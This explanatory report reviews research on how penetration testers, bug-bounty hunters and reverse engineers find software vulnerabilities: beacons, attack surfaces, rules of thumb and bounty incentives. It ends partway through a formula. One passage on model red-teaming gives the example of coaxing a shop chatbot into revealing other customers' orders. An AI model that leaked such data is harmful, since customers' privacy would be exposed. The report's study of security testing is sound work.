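# How expert security auditors and penetration testers find vulnerabilities

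## The work of security testers and how it has been studied

Security testing is the search, with the owner's permission, for flaws in software that an attacker could use. These flaws, usually called vulnerabilities, let someone make a system do what its owners meant to prevent. For example, an online shop might show each invoice at a web address ending in the invoice number. If a customer can change the last digit and see a stranger's invoice, with the stranger's name and home address, the shop has a vulnerability, even though nothing crashes and no error message appears.

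People in several occupations look for flaws like this one. An in-house tester is an employee who checks a company's own software for all kinds of bugs, including security bugs. At the shop, they might come across the invoice problem while checking that discounts print correctly. A white-hat hacker is an outsider who looks for vulnerabilities with permission, either under contract or for a bug bounty, which is a company's standing offer to pay strangers for the flaws they report. A penetration tester is a specialist hired to attack a running system within an agreed scope and time. For example, the shop might agree to a one-week test that covers its website but not its payment provider.

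A code auditor looks for vulnerabilities mainly by reading source code, the text that programmers write. Much of this work now concerns smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. A flaw in a smart contract costs the owners money at once, as the security firm Trail of Bits' *Inside EthCC[8]* (2025) points out, whereas someone who steals data still has to find a way to profit from it. A reverse engineer doesn't have the source code and has to work out what a program does from its compiled form, the machine instructions that the computer runs. A buyer who wants to know whether an electronic door lock's software is safe will probably have to work this way, because few manufacturers publish the source code.

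The job labels overlap. *Understanding Hackers' Work* (Happe and Cito, 2023) treats "penetration tester" and "white-hat hacker" as two names for one job. Reverse engineering is both a skill and an occupation. Malware analysts, who study hostile software, also use it, but to understand an attack rather than find a new flaw.

### Basic terms

The online shop example illustrates most of the vocabulary. Its attack surface is all the places where an outsider's input can reach the system: the login form, the search box, the page where customers upload photographs of damaged goods, and the interface that the phone app uses. An invariant is a condition that must always hold for the system to be secure, for example that customers can read only their own invoices. A tester who suspects that this invariant fails will try to build a proof of concept, a working demonstration that someone can exploit the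 vulnerability. Here it could be a single request from one test account that fetches another account's invoice. If the shop also fails to check whether a delivery note belongs to the customer requesting it, that bug is a variant, a new bug with the same underlying cause as a known one.

Static analysis means studying a program without running it, and dynamic analysis means studying it while it runs. Reading the invoice code to see whether it compares the customer's identity with the invoice's owner is static. Logging in as two different customers and watching what the server returns is dynamic. Fuzzing is also dynamic. The tester feeds a program many altered inputs, such as thousands of slightly corrupted photographs for the upload page, to see whether it malfunctions.

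In research on how programmers read unfamiliar code, a beacon is a recognizable detail, such as a text string or a library call, from which an expert can tell what a piece of code does. *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (Votipka, Rabin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a function that requests a secure random number and then shifts bits several times. An experienced reader will assume that the function does something cryptographic and may not read it line by line.

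Testers also distinguish jobs by how much the client tells them. In black-box testing, they get no inside information, only the scope. In grey-box testing, they get some, perhaps a set of login accounts or a description of the system's architecture. In white-box testing, they get full access, including the source code or, for an AI model, the weights (the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves).

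### Types of assignment

Happe and Cito, of TU Wien, asked twelve professionals to describe their assignments. The professionals described five types, with fairly consistent budgets.

| Assignment | Team size | Effort in days | Covert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability assessment | 1 | 2–4 | Not typically |
| Penetration test | 1–2 | 5–10 | Optional |
| Internal network test | 1–2 | 7–10 | Optional |
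| Operational technology test | 1–2 | 7–10 | Never |
| Red-teaming | 3–4 | 30 or more | Always |

In a vulnerability assessment, the tester aims for coverage, listing every machine and web server in a range of addresses and checking each one against databases of known flaws and common configuration mistakes. There are so many targets that the work has to be heavily automated. A penetration test examines a single target in depth, often custom-written software whose flaws are not listed in any database, so the tester has to find them, mostly by hand. Clients commonly provide a separate copy of the system that the tester is free to break. The interviewees disagreed about the boundary between the two types, and many penetration tests start with a vulnerability scan.

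Internal network tests assume that an intruder has already got in, as in a ransomware attack. The tester starts with a foothold in the company's live network and tries to take over a domain administrator account, which controls the company's Windows machines. A careless test of operational technology, the equipment that runs power plants and factories, could do physical damage, so testers work on it during scheduled downtime. They work closely with the client and may run only attack scenarios agreed in advance.

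In red-teaming, the attackers get a mission, such as reaching a particular source-code repository, and may deceive employees as well as attack machines. They also test how the company's defenders respond, so the work is covert and almost always black-box. They need only one route to the objective, so coverage does not matter. AI companies have borrowed the name for model red-teaming, which means trying to make an AI model, or a product built on it, behave in ways its makers meant to prevent. For example, a tester might try to coax the shop's customer-service chatbot into revealing other people's orders.

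Across all these assignments, Happe and Cito's interviewees repeatedly distinguished between searching for known vulnerabilities and looking for new ones, which some called "hacking configuration" and "hacking programs". A tester who uses a known flaw already has a description of it and needs to find a machine that hasn't been updated. To find a new flaw, a tester has to understand the program well enough to guess where it might go wrong, without knowing whether a flaw exists, and may find nothing.

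Budget mostly determines which of the two a tester does. "You don't hunt for 0-days during an Active Directory assignment", one interviewee said. A 0-day is a flaw still unknown to the software's maker, and Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing a company's accounts. Happe and Cito judge that nobody can set up a fuzzer, run it and interpret its output within a vulnerability assessment of two to four days. Only one of their twelve participants mentioned using fuzzing to find vulnerabilities, and that person was moving to other work because fuzzing took too much time and computing power.

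They therefore separate security practitioners, who may face a different client's application every week, from security researchers, who can stay with one product or one kind of attack for years. Their example of a researcher is James Kettle, who spent several years on HTTP request smuggling, a class of attack on websites. The boundary moves, because a researcher's new flaw becomes a known one once somebody writes a scanner rule for it. Much work also falls between the two. A practitioner who finds the missing invoice check, for example, has found a bug that nobody had reported, but of a familiar type. What people say about a five-day job may therefore be poor evidence of how someone spends five months on a web browser.

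### The four main studies

Most of what researchers know in detail about this work comes from four studies. Daniel Votipka and co-workers published the first in 2018, an interview study comparing in-house testers with white-hat hackers. Votipka and colleagues later watched reverse engineers re-enact their own recent work. For *RE-Mind* (2022), Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues recorded people solving reverse-engineering puzzles on a platform built for the purpose. Happe and Cito's interview study followed in 2023.

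| Study | Participants | Method | What the researchers captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votipka's 2018 interview study | 10 in-house testers, 15 white-hat hackers | Interviews with hierarchical task analysis | People's own accounts of their process |
| Happe and Cito | 12 professionals with at least four years in IT security | Interviews, 55 minutes on average | Accounts of assignments and of how testers think |
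| Votipka and colleagues | 16 reverse engineers | Re-enactment on a shared screen, 70 minutes on average | Actions, with the participant's explanation of each |
| Mantovani and colleagues | 33 experts, 39 novices | Two puzzles on a purpose-built website | 272 hours of logged mouse and keyboard activity |

The 2018 study used hierarchical task analysis, which breaks a goal into steps and each step into smaller ones. This method suits comparing two occupations because the interviewer can set one person's steps beside another's. The study also covered how people learn their skills and deal with the wider community. Votipka and colleagues later wrote that this breadth had left little room for detail on reverse engineering.

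Interviews with experts have a more basic weakness. People who have done something thousands of times stop noticing parts of it, and they cannot report what they do not notice. Happe and Cito's participants said that intuition guided them, and the researchers had to ask follow-up questions to learn what they meant. Happe and Cito sent each transcript back to the interviewee for confirmation, analysed the material separately before comparing their labels, and stopped recruiting only when further interviews brought up nothing new, but they did not watch anyone work. They also raise the possibility of survivorship bias, since testers find flaws in the places they habitually search and may never learn what they missed elsewhere.

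Votipka and colleagues designed the re-enactments to capture steps that experts perform automatically. They adapted the Critical Decision Method, an interview technique from research on how experts such as firefighters and military officers make decisions under real conditions. Each participant picked a program they had recently reverse engineered and repeated the original steps with the same tools on a shared screen, including the dead ends. The interviewer, who had six years of professional experience in reverse engineering, interrupted with questions such as why they looked at a function, what made a string stand out and how they would check a guess.

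The re-enactments were reconstructions in which participants compressed jobs that had taken several hours to weeks into a little over an hour, already knowing how they ended. Votipka and colleagues considered watching people work on an unfamiliar program instead, but decided this would take unreasonably long. Some participants withheld trade secrets, such as their lists of search keywords, though they described the general procedure. Three could show nothing from their normal work, so they used practice programs and explained as they went how a real job would differ. Four of the sixteen participants were malware analysts who did not hunt for vulnerabilities, but this seems to matter less than one might expect because both groups worked in much the same way.

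Mantovani and colleagues built a website that imitated a disassembler, the standard tool for displaying machine instructions in readable form, but blurred everything except the block of instructions under the mouse pointer. The site's logs showed what each person was looking at and for how long, but not why. Because 72 people worked on identical programs, the researchers could run statistical tests. They tested many hypotheses, so they lowered the threshold for a significant result from 0.05 to 0.0012.

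This setup made the work less realistic. The two programs had 146 and 207 lines of source code, tiny by commercial standards. Participants could not run them or use a decompiler, a tool that turns machine instructions back into something like source code. The blurring discouraged the quick glances that people make in ordinary work. Participants had to work out which input would make the program print a success message, not find a vulnerability. The recordings are therefore evidence about understanding code, which is only part of vulnerability hunting.

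Another limitation is that Mantovani and colleagues defined experts by their speed. They asked participants how often they did reverse engineering, took the slowest person who answered "often" or "usually", and counted everyone faster than that person's 172 minutes as an expert. This guaranteed that experts would be faster than novices. Differences in what the two groups looked at, and in what order, are more informative, but they are still differences between fast and slow solvers. Mantovani and colleagues concede that a good reverse engineer may simply be meticulous.

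### Who took part, and what the counts mean

The samples are small and lopsided. Fifteen of the sixteen reverse engineers whom Votipka and colleagues watched were men, and 63 percent were under thirty. Happe and Cito recruited only men, which they regretted, all from roughly Central Europe, and half of them worked mainly on web applications. These proportions may be close to those of the wider population. Votipka and colleagues found their sample similar to figures from two bug-bounty platforms, one of which, Bugcrowd, reported that 91 percent of its hunters were male. But bounty hunting is only one of the occupations this report covers.

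In addition, all the participants volunteered. Of the 68 people who answered the screening questionnaire for the re-enactments, 42 had enough experience and 16 were interviewed. Mantovani and colleagues offered no payment and recruited from university students and top teams in capture-the-flag contests, where players break into programs written for the occasion. Of the 95 people who responded, 72 finished both puzzles. All these groups probably include few people who are secretive, overworked or bound by confidentiality agreements.

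Votipka and colleagues report how many interview participants mentioned each practice, but they chose not to test differences between participants statistically, because someone may follow a practice without mentioning it. For example, if seven of sixteen participants say they run a program early on to see how it behaves, the other nine may do so too. The counts are therefore not estimates of how common a practice is among testers in general, and a practice that only two people mention may still be widespread.

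None of the four studies measured whether the habits it describes help testers find more vulnerabilities. Participants qualified as experts through years of experience, self-assessment, reputation or speed. People who make a living finding flaws presumably do some things right, but these study designs cannot show which of their shared habits help.

The largest gap is in research on code auditors. None of the four studies recruited them as a group, and much of what follows about reading code comes from people who read machine instructions. The nearest recent work on auditors, *Do We Agree on What an “Audit” Is?*, analyzes 160 smart-contract audit reports from 26 firms. It covers how auditors define their scope, label the severity of flaws and check fixes, and shows wide differences between firms. However, there is little to learn from a finished report about how the auditor searched for flaws.

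### Newer recordings and the arrival of AI tools

Two studies from 2026 come closer to real conditions. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) studied how analysts work with AI language models by logging 48 people, half of them novices, for more than 109 hours as they analysed two programs. These programs did contain vulnerabilities, and participants used IDA Pro, a professional reverse-engineering tool, but again did not run the code. Of the 48 participants, 39 agreed moderately or strongly that the tasks were representative of real-world software. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) later gave autonomous AI agents the same two programs and compared their routes through the code with the human recordings.

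Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, studied penetration testing itself. They paid 40 people to attack identical copies of a practice network for eight hours each, black-box and with a fixed scope, and recorded their screens. The participants were paired by experience, and one randomly chosen member of each pair could use an AI coding agent. Two experts then graded every flaw that participants had demonstrated, so the study measured results as well as behaviour, which none of the four older studies did for vulnerabilities. It covered only one network and one AI model, so it is unclear how far the results generalize.

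The four main studies describe people working before AI tools were common. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK*, a survey of the published evidence, that AI agents have since found, confirmed and repaired vulnerabilities in real software with no human involved. Human testers have also changed how they work. In a survey that Yu and colleagues ran alongside their experiment, 159 of 167 respondents had used AI tools for penetration testing in the previous twelve months, and most of those 159 relied mainly on general coding agents. The respondents were volunteers from public security communities with a median of three years' experience, and 64 did not work in security, so the figure for experienced professionals could well differ.

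## How experts build a picture of an unfamiliar program

Most commercial programs are too long to read in full, so testers have to learn enough about a program to decide which parts deserve attention. The in-house testers and white-hat hackers in Votipka's 2018 interview study described much the same six-step process: information gathering, program understanding, attack surface, exploration, vulnerability recognition, and reporting.

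### The discovery cycle

Suppose a white-hat hacker takes on the online shop with the faulty invoice page. To gather information, they might read the bounty rules and find out which web software the shop runs on. To understand the program, they place a few orders and watch what the browser sends to the server. They then map the attack surface, which includes the invoice number in the web address. During exploration, they try things such as changing that number. If another customer's invoice comes up, the hacker has to recognize that this is a vulnerability and not, say, a sample document. Finally, they write a report that lets the shop reproduce and fix the problem.

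Testers keep learning about a program throughout their search, because they repeatedly study how it works, identify its attack surface and explore it until they find a flaw. Even a failed attempt can teach them about the program. For example, an error message might mention a warehouse system they had not known about, which gives them more to understand and new inputs to try.

These steps come from interviews, and real work is probably messier. Votipka and colleagues later used re-enactments to look more closely at how reverse engineers understand a program without its source code. They divide the process into three phases: overview, sub-component scanning and focused experimentation. A reverse engineer first gets a rough idea of the whole program, then skims the functions (blocks of code that each do one job) that look promising, and then tests specific guesses. The results of each test guide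 further scanning, so the last two phases form a loop.

### Getting an overview

The sixteen participants generally did not know in advance how a program was organized. Seven said they started with a guess based on experience. For instance, a reverse engineer can assume that a secure messaging app encrypts its messages without knowing which algorithm it uses or where in the code the encryption happens.

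Fifteen of the sixteen participants began by listing the program's strings and library calls. Strings are pieces of text, such as error messages, and library calls run ready-made code for tasks such as opening files or connecting to a network. Compilation usually removes comments and many names, but leaves much of the text and many of the calls. One participant searched a router's software for "httpd", a common name for a web server, because he expected to find configuration details near it.

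Seven participants also ran the program to see how it behaved. One of them started an application and saw a pop-up about the free version's limited features. He saw nowhere to type in an access code, so within a few minutes of ordinary use he had inferred that the program used a web service to check whether the user had paid. To find a place to start in the code, he searched the machine instructions for the pop-up's text, because he expected the licence check to be close to it.

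A few participants looked at other information, such as the file's metadata, the images that came with it or the protections built into it. One had learned to check early whether a program loads at a random memory address, because if it does, an attacker needs a way to discover that address. He had been "burned in the past" by working for a long time without realizing that the address was random.

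Five participants said they sometimes skip the overview and start with the main function, where a program's own code begins, if it is clear where the important behaviour starts. When participants do make an overview, they use experience and a few simple rules to decide which of the listed items to pursue.

### Scanning for beacons

Fifteen participants then scanned the functions they had picked out, looking for beacons instead of reading every line. One explained that "it's really easy to get caught in the weeds". Votipka and colleagues recorded many kinds of beacon.

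| Beacon | Participants who used it | Example of an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Library calls | 15 | A call that looks up other functions by name suggests that malware is hiding what it does |
| Strings | 15 | A list of popular websites suggests a test of the internet connection |
| Control-flow patterns | 13 | Code that compares one value with many fixed numbers may be identifying the product model |
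| Constants | 11 | A particular starting value identifies the MD5 algorithm |
| Variable names | 11 | A variable called "hold" in a card game suggests poker |
| Instructions chosen by the compiler | 8 | Instructions that only save values at the start of a function are safe to skip |
| Position in the program | 6 | A function that runs after the main one probably cleans up |
| Function prototypes | 5 | The list of a function's inputs shows what types of data it handles |

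Twelve participants drew conclusions from sequences of beacons. A malware analyst, for example, first noticed the addresses of several well-known websites in a function. He then saw calls that tried to connect to each one, and a check that returned a non-zero value if a connection succeeded. He had often seen this combination in malware that checks whether it is online, so he could say what the function did without working through the details.

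Earlier research found that programmers struggle when the variable names in source code are obscured. Reverse engineers face this problem all the time, and Votipka and colleagues think they compensate with clues that ordinary programmers rarely need, such as control flow and traces left by the compiler.

Beacons can also let an analyst stop a close reading early. One participant, working on a card game, found a short function with no obvious clues and started to read it line by line. He soon noticed that it counted from 0 to 51 and realized it was handling a deck of cards. He knew enough for his purpose, so he stopped reading and returned to the code that had called the function.

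Recognizing a beacon is an efficient way to learn what code is for, but it supports only a guess. A function can look like a standard encryption routine and still differ from it in one important detail. One participant who recognized the Blowfish encryption algorithm in malware downloaded a public version and ran both on the same file to check whether the malware's author had changed anything.

### Following one value through the code

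An expert can ignore much of a program's code and still reach a firm conclusion, as one participant did when searching for a memory error. The program's main function set aside memory for a value, x, called a second function, id_alloc, and then read x. If id_alloc could finish without writing to x, the program would read whatever earlier work had left in that memory. Such bugs can expose secret data or let an attacker influence what the program does next.

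He therefore needed to know whether id_alloc had any route that did not write to x. His disassembler showed the function as a diagram with four possible routes. He followed each one from the bottom up, looking only for an instruction that wrote to x, and moved on as soon as he found one. This ruled out two routes. The other two had no such instruction, so his suspicion could still be correct.

But the main function also checked id_alloc's return value and shut the program down if it was −1. The bug was real only if some route left x unwritten and returned something other than −1. He rechecked the two remaining routes, this time looking only at the return value, and found that both returned −1. The program would always stop before it read an unwritten x, so there was no vulnerability.

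Someone who read only id_alloc would have reported a flaw that did not exist. The code is safe only because the main function checks its result. A programmer who later called id_alloc elsewhere and forgot the check could create the bug the auditor was looking for.

### Reading closely and keeping notes

Once participants had a specific question, most preferred to answer it by running the program under controlled conditions. Nine said they read code line by line when the alternatives would take too much effort. One did so because the program ran on a cheap camera whose hardware would have taken a long time to emulate on his computer. Another wanted to get around a few checks that developers had added after Google's Project Zero security team found flaws in their system, so he needed to know exactly what each check did.

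Votipka and colleagues did not see anyone read more than 50 lines closely. This does not show how much code an expert reads closely during a whole job, because the participants were re-enacting much longer jobs in shortened form and none of them named a limit. How closely they read also varied a lot, even within one person's session.

Experts also rename and annotate code as they come to understand it. Fourteen participants renamed variables, and fourteen took notes. One participant changed the label "40F880" to "read file" as soon as he knew what the call did, and could then understand it wherever it appeared. Another said he could usually hold two operations in his head and would probably write down anything longer.

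Nine participants used a decompiler to make the code more readable, although decompilers make mistakes. One spent most of his time in a decompiler because he knew the "specific ways" it went wrong. When its output contained an infinite loop that made no sense, he suspected a decompiler error, reasoning that programmers rarely do anything very odd.

### What experts and novices look at

Mantovani and colleagues recorded in finer detail how 33 experts and 39 novices worked on two puzzles. The first was a small server that printed a success message when a third client connected. The second checked whether a list of numbers was sorted and had at least four entries. Both contained functions unrelated to the solution. The programs consisted of 155 basic blocks, short runs of instructions with no branches inside them, and people needed only 94 to solve the puzzles.

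| Measure | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for both puzzles | 92 minutes | 340 minutes |
| Average number of visits to blocks | 1,368 | 4,326 |
| Blocks never opened (median person) | 24 | 6 |
| Blocks visited only once | 28% | 10% |
| Blocks dismissed after one look of under two seconds | 22% | 7% |
| Typical length of the first visit to a block | 1.5 seconds | 1.3 seconds |
| Typical total time on a block | 16.3 seconds | 73.4 seconds |

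The number of visits is less informative than it looks, because people who spend longer on a puzzle tend to click on more things. Novices made about three times as many visits as experts but took nearly four times as long, and Mantovani and colleagues had used speed to decide who counted as an expert.

The percentages are better evidence. Both groups spent about the same time on their first look at a new block, and the small difference was not statistically significant, but experts were more likely never to return. Mantovani and colleagues take this to mean that experts learn more from the first look, which fits what Votipka's participants said about beacons. However, a novice who understood a block but did not trust their own judgement would also have gone back to it, and the logs do not show why a novice returned.

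Experts and novices spent similar shares of their time on irrelevant code, although Mantovani and colleagues had also expected the experts' share to be smaller. Irrelevant functions took up 13.1 percent of the experts' time and 12.5 percent of the novices' in the first puzzle, and 8.3 and 8.6 percent in the second. Experts opened fewer irrelevant blocks and spent fewer minutes on them, but they were faster at everything else too. The researchers suggest that novices were so slow on the difficult parts that the time they wasted elsewhere looked small by comparison.

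Familiarity with code seems to affect reading time more than the code's length does. The number of instructions in a block correlated only weakly with the time people spent on it (between 0.29 and 0.37, where 1 would be a perfect match). Novices took 4.8 times as long as experts on a function that checked whether the input was a number, but 2.7 times as long on a more complicated one that checked whether a list was sorted. Reverse engineers see number checks all the time, so experts probably recognized this one at once. Twenty blocks slowed several novices but did not slow experts in the same way. Ten of these were only three instructions long, and many contained unusual instructions or required the reader to picture how the program had arranged its data in memory.

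### Does the order of reading matter?

Most people in both groups started from the main function and worked forward. Some started from the success message and worked backward to find out what would trigger it. Experts did this more often than novices (eight compared with five in the second puzzle). Only novices went through the functions one after another regardless of what each function did, four of them in the first puzzle and eight in the second.

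Mantovani and colleagues then tested whether people's strategies were related to how quickly they finished. They compared forward, backward and sequential reading, and they compared people who followed each chain of functions to its end with people who looked at all the neighbouring functions first. They found no significant relationship in either puzzle, with p-values from 0.14 to 0.20. Some groups were tiny (only two people predominantly followed chains to the end in the first puzzle), so the tests could easily have missed a real effect. Still, these results don't support teaching any one of these routes as the expert way to read a program.

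In earlier studies of source code, programmers had typically looked through about 70 percent of the code in the first 30 percent of their time. In Mantovani and colleagues' study, only 36 percent of the experts did this, compared with 69 percent of the novices, and the five fastest experts made no initial survey at all. These results on overviews may not contradict Votipka's model, because Votipka's participants got their overview mainly from lists of strings and library calls, which a person can read without opening any blocks of code. An overview is also less necessary when a program has about 200 lines, and Mantovani and colleagues expect surveys to be more common with larger programs.

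The blurred screen may also have affected these results by making quick glances harder, which may have discouraged people from surveying the code. The researchers also ignored visits shorter than half a second, because the pointer might only have been passing over. They think people would dismiss blocks faster on a normal screen, but they couldn't test this, because without the blurring they would have had no record of where people looked. Screen layout also had an influence, since at a fork in the code both groups opened the closer block first nearly nine times out of ten.

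### Evidence from other reverse-engineering tasks

*Decomperson* (Burk, Pagani and colleagues, 2022) measured understanding differently, through a 24-hour competition in which people had to write source code that would compile to exactly the same machine instructions as a given program. Anyone who manages this has understood everything the program does, and a computer can score partial attempts. The 188 participants submitted 35,530 attempts at 23 small programs, and 91 participants reproduced at least one program perfectly.

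The competitors first outlined the whole program, with a rough version of each function, and then completed one function at a time. Most changes were small, about five lines on average, and 82 percent of the attempts that the researchers could classify changed only one function. Burk and colleagues treat each attempt as a hypothesis about how the original programmer wrote the code. They match the outlining to Votipka's overview and scanning phases, and the function-by-function work to focused experimentation.

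This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the competition encouraged people to work in this order. In some languages, the scoring tool could not find a function until competitors had declared its inputs correctly, so they had to start with an outline. The tool also showed each function separately. Competitors had to reproduce everything, so the results show little about how experts decide what to skip. Most competitors were also students or hobbyists.

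The competition did, however, support the earlier study's finding on reading order. Burk and colleagues found no significant difference between beginners and experts in which functions they tackled first, and concluded that the order was a matter of personal preference. Experience made a modest difference with programs written in C, which most competitors knew well, and a larger difference with the other languages, where fewer competitors would have recognized the patterns the compiler produces.

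Similar evidence comes from computer chips, where reverse engineers work with a map of logic components and connections instead of a list of instructions. For *An Exploratory Study of Hardware Reverse Engineering Technical and Cognitive Processes* (2020), Becker, Wiesen and colleagues gave eight students 14 weeks of training and then asked them to remove a hidden watermark from a design with 4,653 components. On average, the students spent 12 percent of their time finding 50 candidate components, 58 percent working out which 30 of them carried the watermark, and 30 percent altering those 30.

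Becker and colleagues found all three phases in every student's work, but this was almost inevitable, because nobody can remove a watermark before finding it. The students took much longer to check the candidates than to find them, which suggests that recognizing something promising may take less effort than checking it. However, they had a head start because the researchers had given them a paper explaining how the watermark worked. Vulnerability hunters rarely get such a precise description of their target.

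The slowest student took 398 minutes and the fastest 169. Both had trouble extracting data from the components, but the slower student was stuck on this step for 72 minutes and the faster for ten. The faster student wrote fewer scripts (short programs that search or change the design), but 53 percent of his contained syntax errors, compared with 27 percent of the slower student's. He still did better, apparently because he split the problem into parts and was already thinking about the removal while he worked on the extraction. A professional given the same task took 162 minutes, only seven minutes less than the fastest student. One professional is too few for a general conclusion, but the result shows that focused training can bring someone close to an expert's speed on a narrow task.

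### How developers read code when they know its purpose

Developers also have to understand unfamiliar code when they review their colleagues' proposed changes. Gullstrand Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält (2025), in *Code Review as Decision-Making*, observed ten developers during 34 reviews at a software company. The developers began by asking what the change was for and who had written it. One asked, "what are we trying to solve here, really?" The developers found answers in the team's task list, in earlier comments and in what they knew about their colleagues. One reviewer noticed that the author used to be in charge of a testing framework, and inferred that the change would come with proper tests.

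These questions about context made up 27 percent of the coded material. The developers then repeatedly worked out what the code did, judged it and decided what to look at next, rarely returning to the opening questions. Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Code Review Comprehension*, saw a similar pattern when they watched ten experienced reviewers handle 25 real changes, the largest affecting more than 34,000 lines. These reviewers also built up the context first. As they read the code, they compared it with the solution they had expected and the one they considered ideal.

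Votipka and colleagues regard the overview phase as unique to reverse engineering, because developers usually know which part of a program concerns them and can ask the people who wrote it. The review studies suggest that the difference is smaller. Reviewers also need an overview, but they can get much of it from people and documents, while a reverse engineer has to piece it together from strings and library calls. Code auditors are probably in between. They can read the names and comments in the source code, and may have a specification, but they know less than a colleague would about why the code looks the way it does.

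Both groups of researchers explain expertise with the psychologist Gary Klein's model of recognition-primed decisions. Klein found that experienced fire commanders usually recognize a situation as similar to an earlier one and take the first action that seems likely to work, rather than listing and comparing their options. In the re-enactments, fifteen of the sixteen reverse engineers used similarities with past cases to form their guesses. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues think the model also explains an earlier finding that even experienced programmers can need up to a year to become effective reviewers at a new company. They already know how to read code, but they still have to learn the patterns of that codebase and team.

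Reviewers can also judge code against a purpose they learned elsewhere. A reverse engineer has often inferred a program's purpose from its behavior, which makes it harder to notice when the two differ. General knowledge sometimes helps, since anyone can guess that a shop's invoices should be private. But if the shop requires a second employee to approve large refunds and the program never checks for that approval, an outsider who has only the program may see nothing wrong.

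## How experts choose where to look

Even a software maker's own staff often lack the resources to review an entire code base (Theisen, Murphy and Williams, 2017, *Risk-based attack surface approximation*). A penetration tester with a one-week contract has far less time, so they have to choose which parts to examine.

The choice matters because most code contains no known vulnerability. In *Predicting Vulnerable Software Components* (2007), Neuhaus, Zimmermann and colleagues grouped 13,111 files from Mozilla, the project behind the Firefox browser, into 10,452 components and traced past security fixes to them. Only 424 components (about 4 percent) had ever needed a security fix. Someone who picked components at random would have had to read about 25 to reach one with a known vulnerability.

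### Starting from the attack surface

An outsider can exploit a flaw only if their input can reach it, so testers look for the places where input enters. Participants in Votipka's 2018 interview study distinguished direct inputs from indirect ones. An attacker sends a direct input straight to the program, for example by typing in an online shop's search box. An indirect input reaches the program by way of another component. For example, a customer's name might sit harmlessly in the shop's database until the warehouse's label-printing program reads it a week later. Only the more experienced participants, four in-house testers and ten white-hat hackers, mentioned indirect inputs.

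Indirect inputs are easy to miss because the damage happens away from where the input was entered. Happe and Cito note that testers have trouble tracing such an attack back to the request that started it. A tester who registers at an online shop under a malicious name and gets a normal welcome page may well conclude that the shop handles names safely.

Companies can also estimate the attack surface automatically. *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* (2015) does this with users' crash reports, which list the functions that were running when a program failed. It treats the code in those reports as part of the attack surface. In a trial on Windows 8, 48.4 percent of the binaries (compiled program files) appeared in crash reports, and those binaries contained 94.6 percent of the known vulnerabilities.

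That is a good reason to start with the attack surface, but half of Windows is still too much for anyone to read. In *Advanced Metrics for Risk-Based Attack Surface Approximation*, Theisen and Williams used nine million crashes from each of Windows 8 and Windows 8.1, and found that vulnerabilities were more likely near the "edge" of the system. The attack surface they found also changed over time, so a tester who returns to a client after a year can't rely on the old map of it.

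### Rules of thumb

Votipka's participants used rules of thumb to narrow the search further. The most common was to look for code that had received little testing, which five of the ten in-house testers and eleven of the fifteen hackers mentioned. Three testers and nine hackers looked in places where people had found bugs before.

Participants also mentioned new code, old code and rarely used features. Few people have had time to test a feature that the shop launched yesterday, and a payment page from 2009 may predate the attacks that a tester would try today. But a tester who checks both new and old code skips only the code in between, so these two rules don't narrow the search much unless the tester has some idea of which one suits the program.

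Another rule was to look for signs that the developers had misunderstood a component they were using. For example, the shop's programmers might have added a ready-made login system and then called its functions in an order that makes no sense. If they misunderstood one part of it, they may have misunderstood others.

The intuition that Happe and Cito's participants described came partly from specific cues. Testers noticed some features because they consider them hard to build safely, such as file uploads and the processing of XML, a format for structured data. "If there's an upload function, I am interested", one said. Testers also distrusted some technologies, most often the programming language PHP. One said they always felt happy to find an application using it.

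Testers also chose where to look based on their own experience. A former C and C++ programmer looked for the errors they used to make. Others relied on what they knew about a repeat client, or looked for a type of flaw because they had recently read about it. These ways of choosing a starting point take little effort, but two testers with different careers could start in quite different places.

Tools also influence where people spend their time. Happe and Cito's web testers put most of their effort into checking whether one user can reach another user's data, as with the shop's invoices. Automated tools do this badly because they have no information about who should be allowed to see what. They are much better at finding injection flaws, in which a program treats a user's input as a command. Several testers said they now rarely see the injection flaws that were common ten years ago, and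 suspected that modern web frameworks prevent them by default.

### How pay changes the search

Bug bounties usually pay only the first person to report a flaw. Votipka's interviews revealed two ways of making a living under this rule. Some hackers develop rare knowledge so they can attack hard targets where they have few competitors. Others hurry to newly opened bounty programs to find the easy bugs first.

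In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) studied how bounty hunters pick programs. They asked 56 hunters to list everything that influenced them, had 159 rate the importance of each factor, and interviewed 24. They used the ratings to calculate a worth score, π, for each factor, where the chance that a hunter rates factor j above factor k is π<sub>j</sub> / (π<sub>j</sub> + π<sub>k</sub>).

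| Factor in choosing a program | Worth score | Chance that a hunter rates scope higher |
|---|---|---|
| Scope (which systems and bug types the program accepts) | 0.156 | – |
| Expected reward | 0.120 | 57% |
| Familiarity with the technology | 0.113 | 58% |
| Saturation (how many others have already looked) | 0.047 | 77% |
| Age of the program | 0.023 | 87% |

Scope ranked first, narrowly ahead of reward. Fifteen interviewees preferred a wide scope, mostly because a larger attack surface should contain more bugs. Fifteen also implied that they preferred technologies they knew, because they could find bugs in them more easily.

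The low score for age suggests that rushing to new programs is only one of several strategies. Twelve interviewees preferred newer programs, and eleven used age as a rough guide to saturation. But six preferred older programs, for reasons such as the company's experience in handling reports. One hunter sometimes looked for programs that paid nothing, because vulnerabilities were easy to find there.

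Hunters also differed in which bugs they went after. Three specialists in severe bugs wanted large rewards for those and cared less about the rewards for other bugs. Another three looked mainly at the payments for minor and moderate bugs, because they doubted they would find anything critical. Two avoided bugs they thought were popular with other hunters, since a duplicate report often earns nothing.

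Hunters described these preferences themselves, and Akgul and colleagues didn't check them against the bugs each person reported. Still, the incentives could easily leave parts of a system untested. If the shop offers a bounty for its website but excludes the label-printing program, hunters have no financial reason to test that program, however weak it is. One interviewee pointed out that real adversaries "don't have scopes, they just hit the target".

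### Searching broadly or deeply

Testers who could work on many programs also have to decide how long to stay with each one. Nosco, Marrero and colleagues (2020), in *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, think that hackers tend to commit to one piece of software too early, before they have any sign that it contains bugs. They added a step called targeting to the start of Votipka's discovery cycle. In this step, a team divides a large system into separate targets and ranks them by expected profit:

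P = (L × V) − (T × S)

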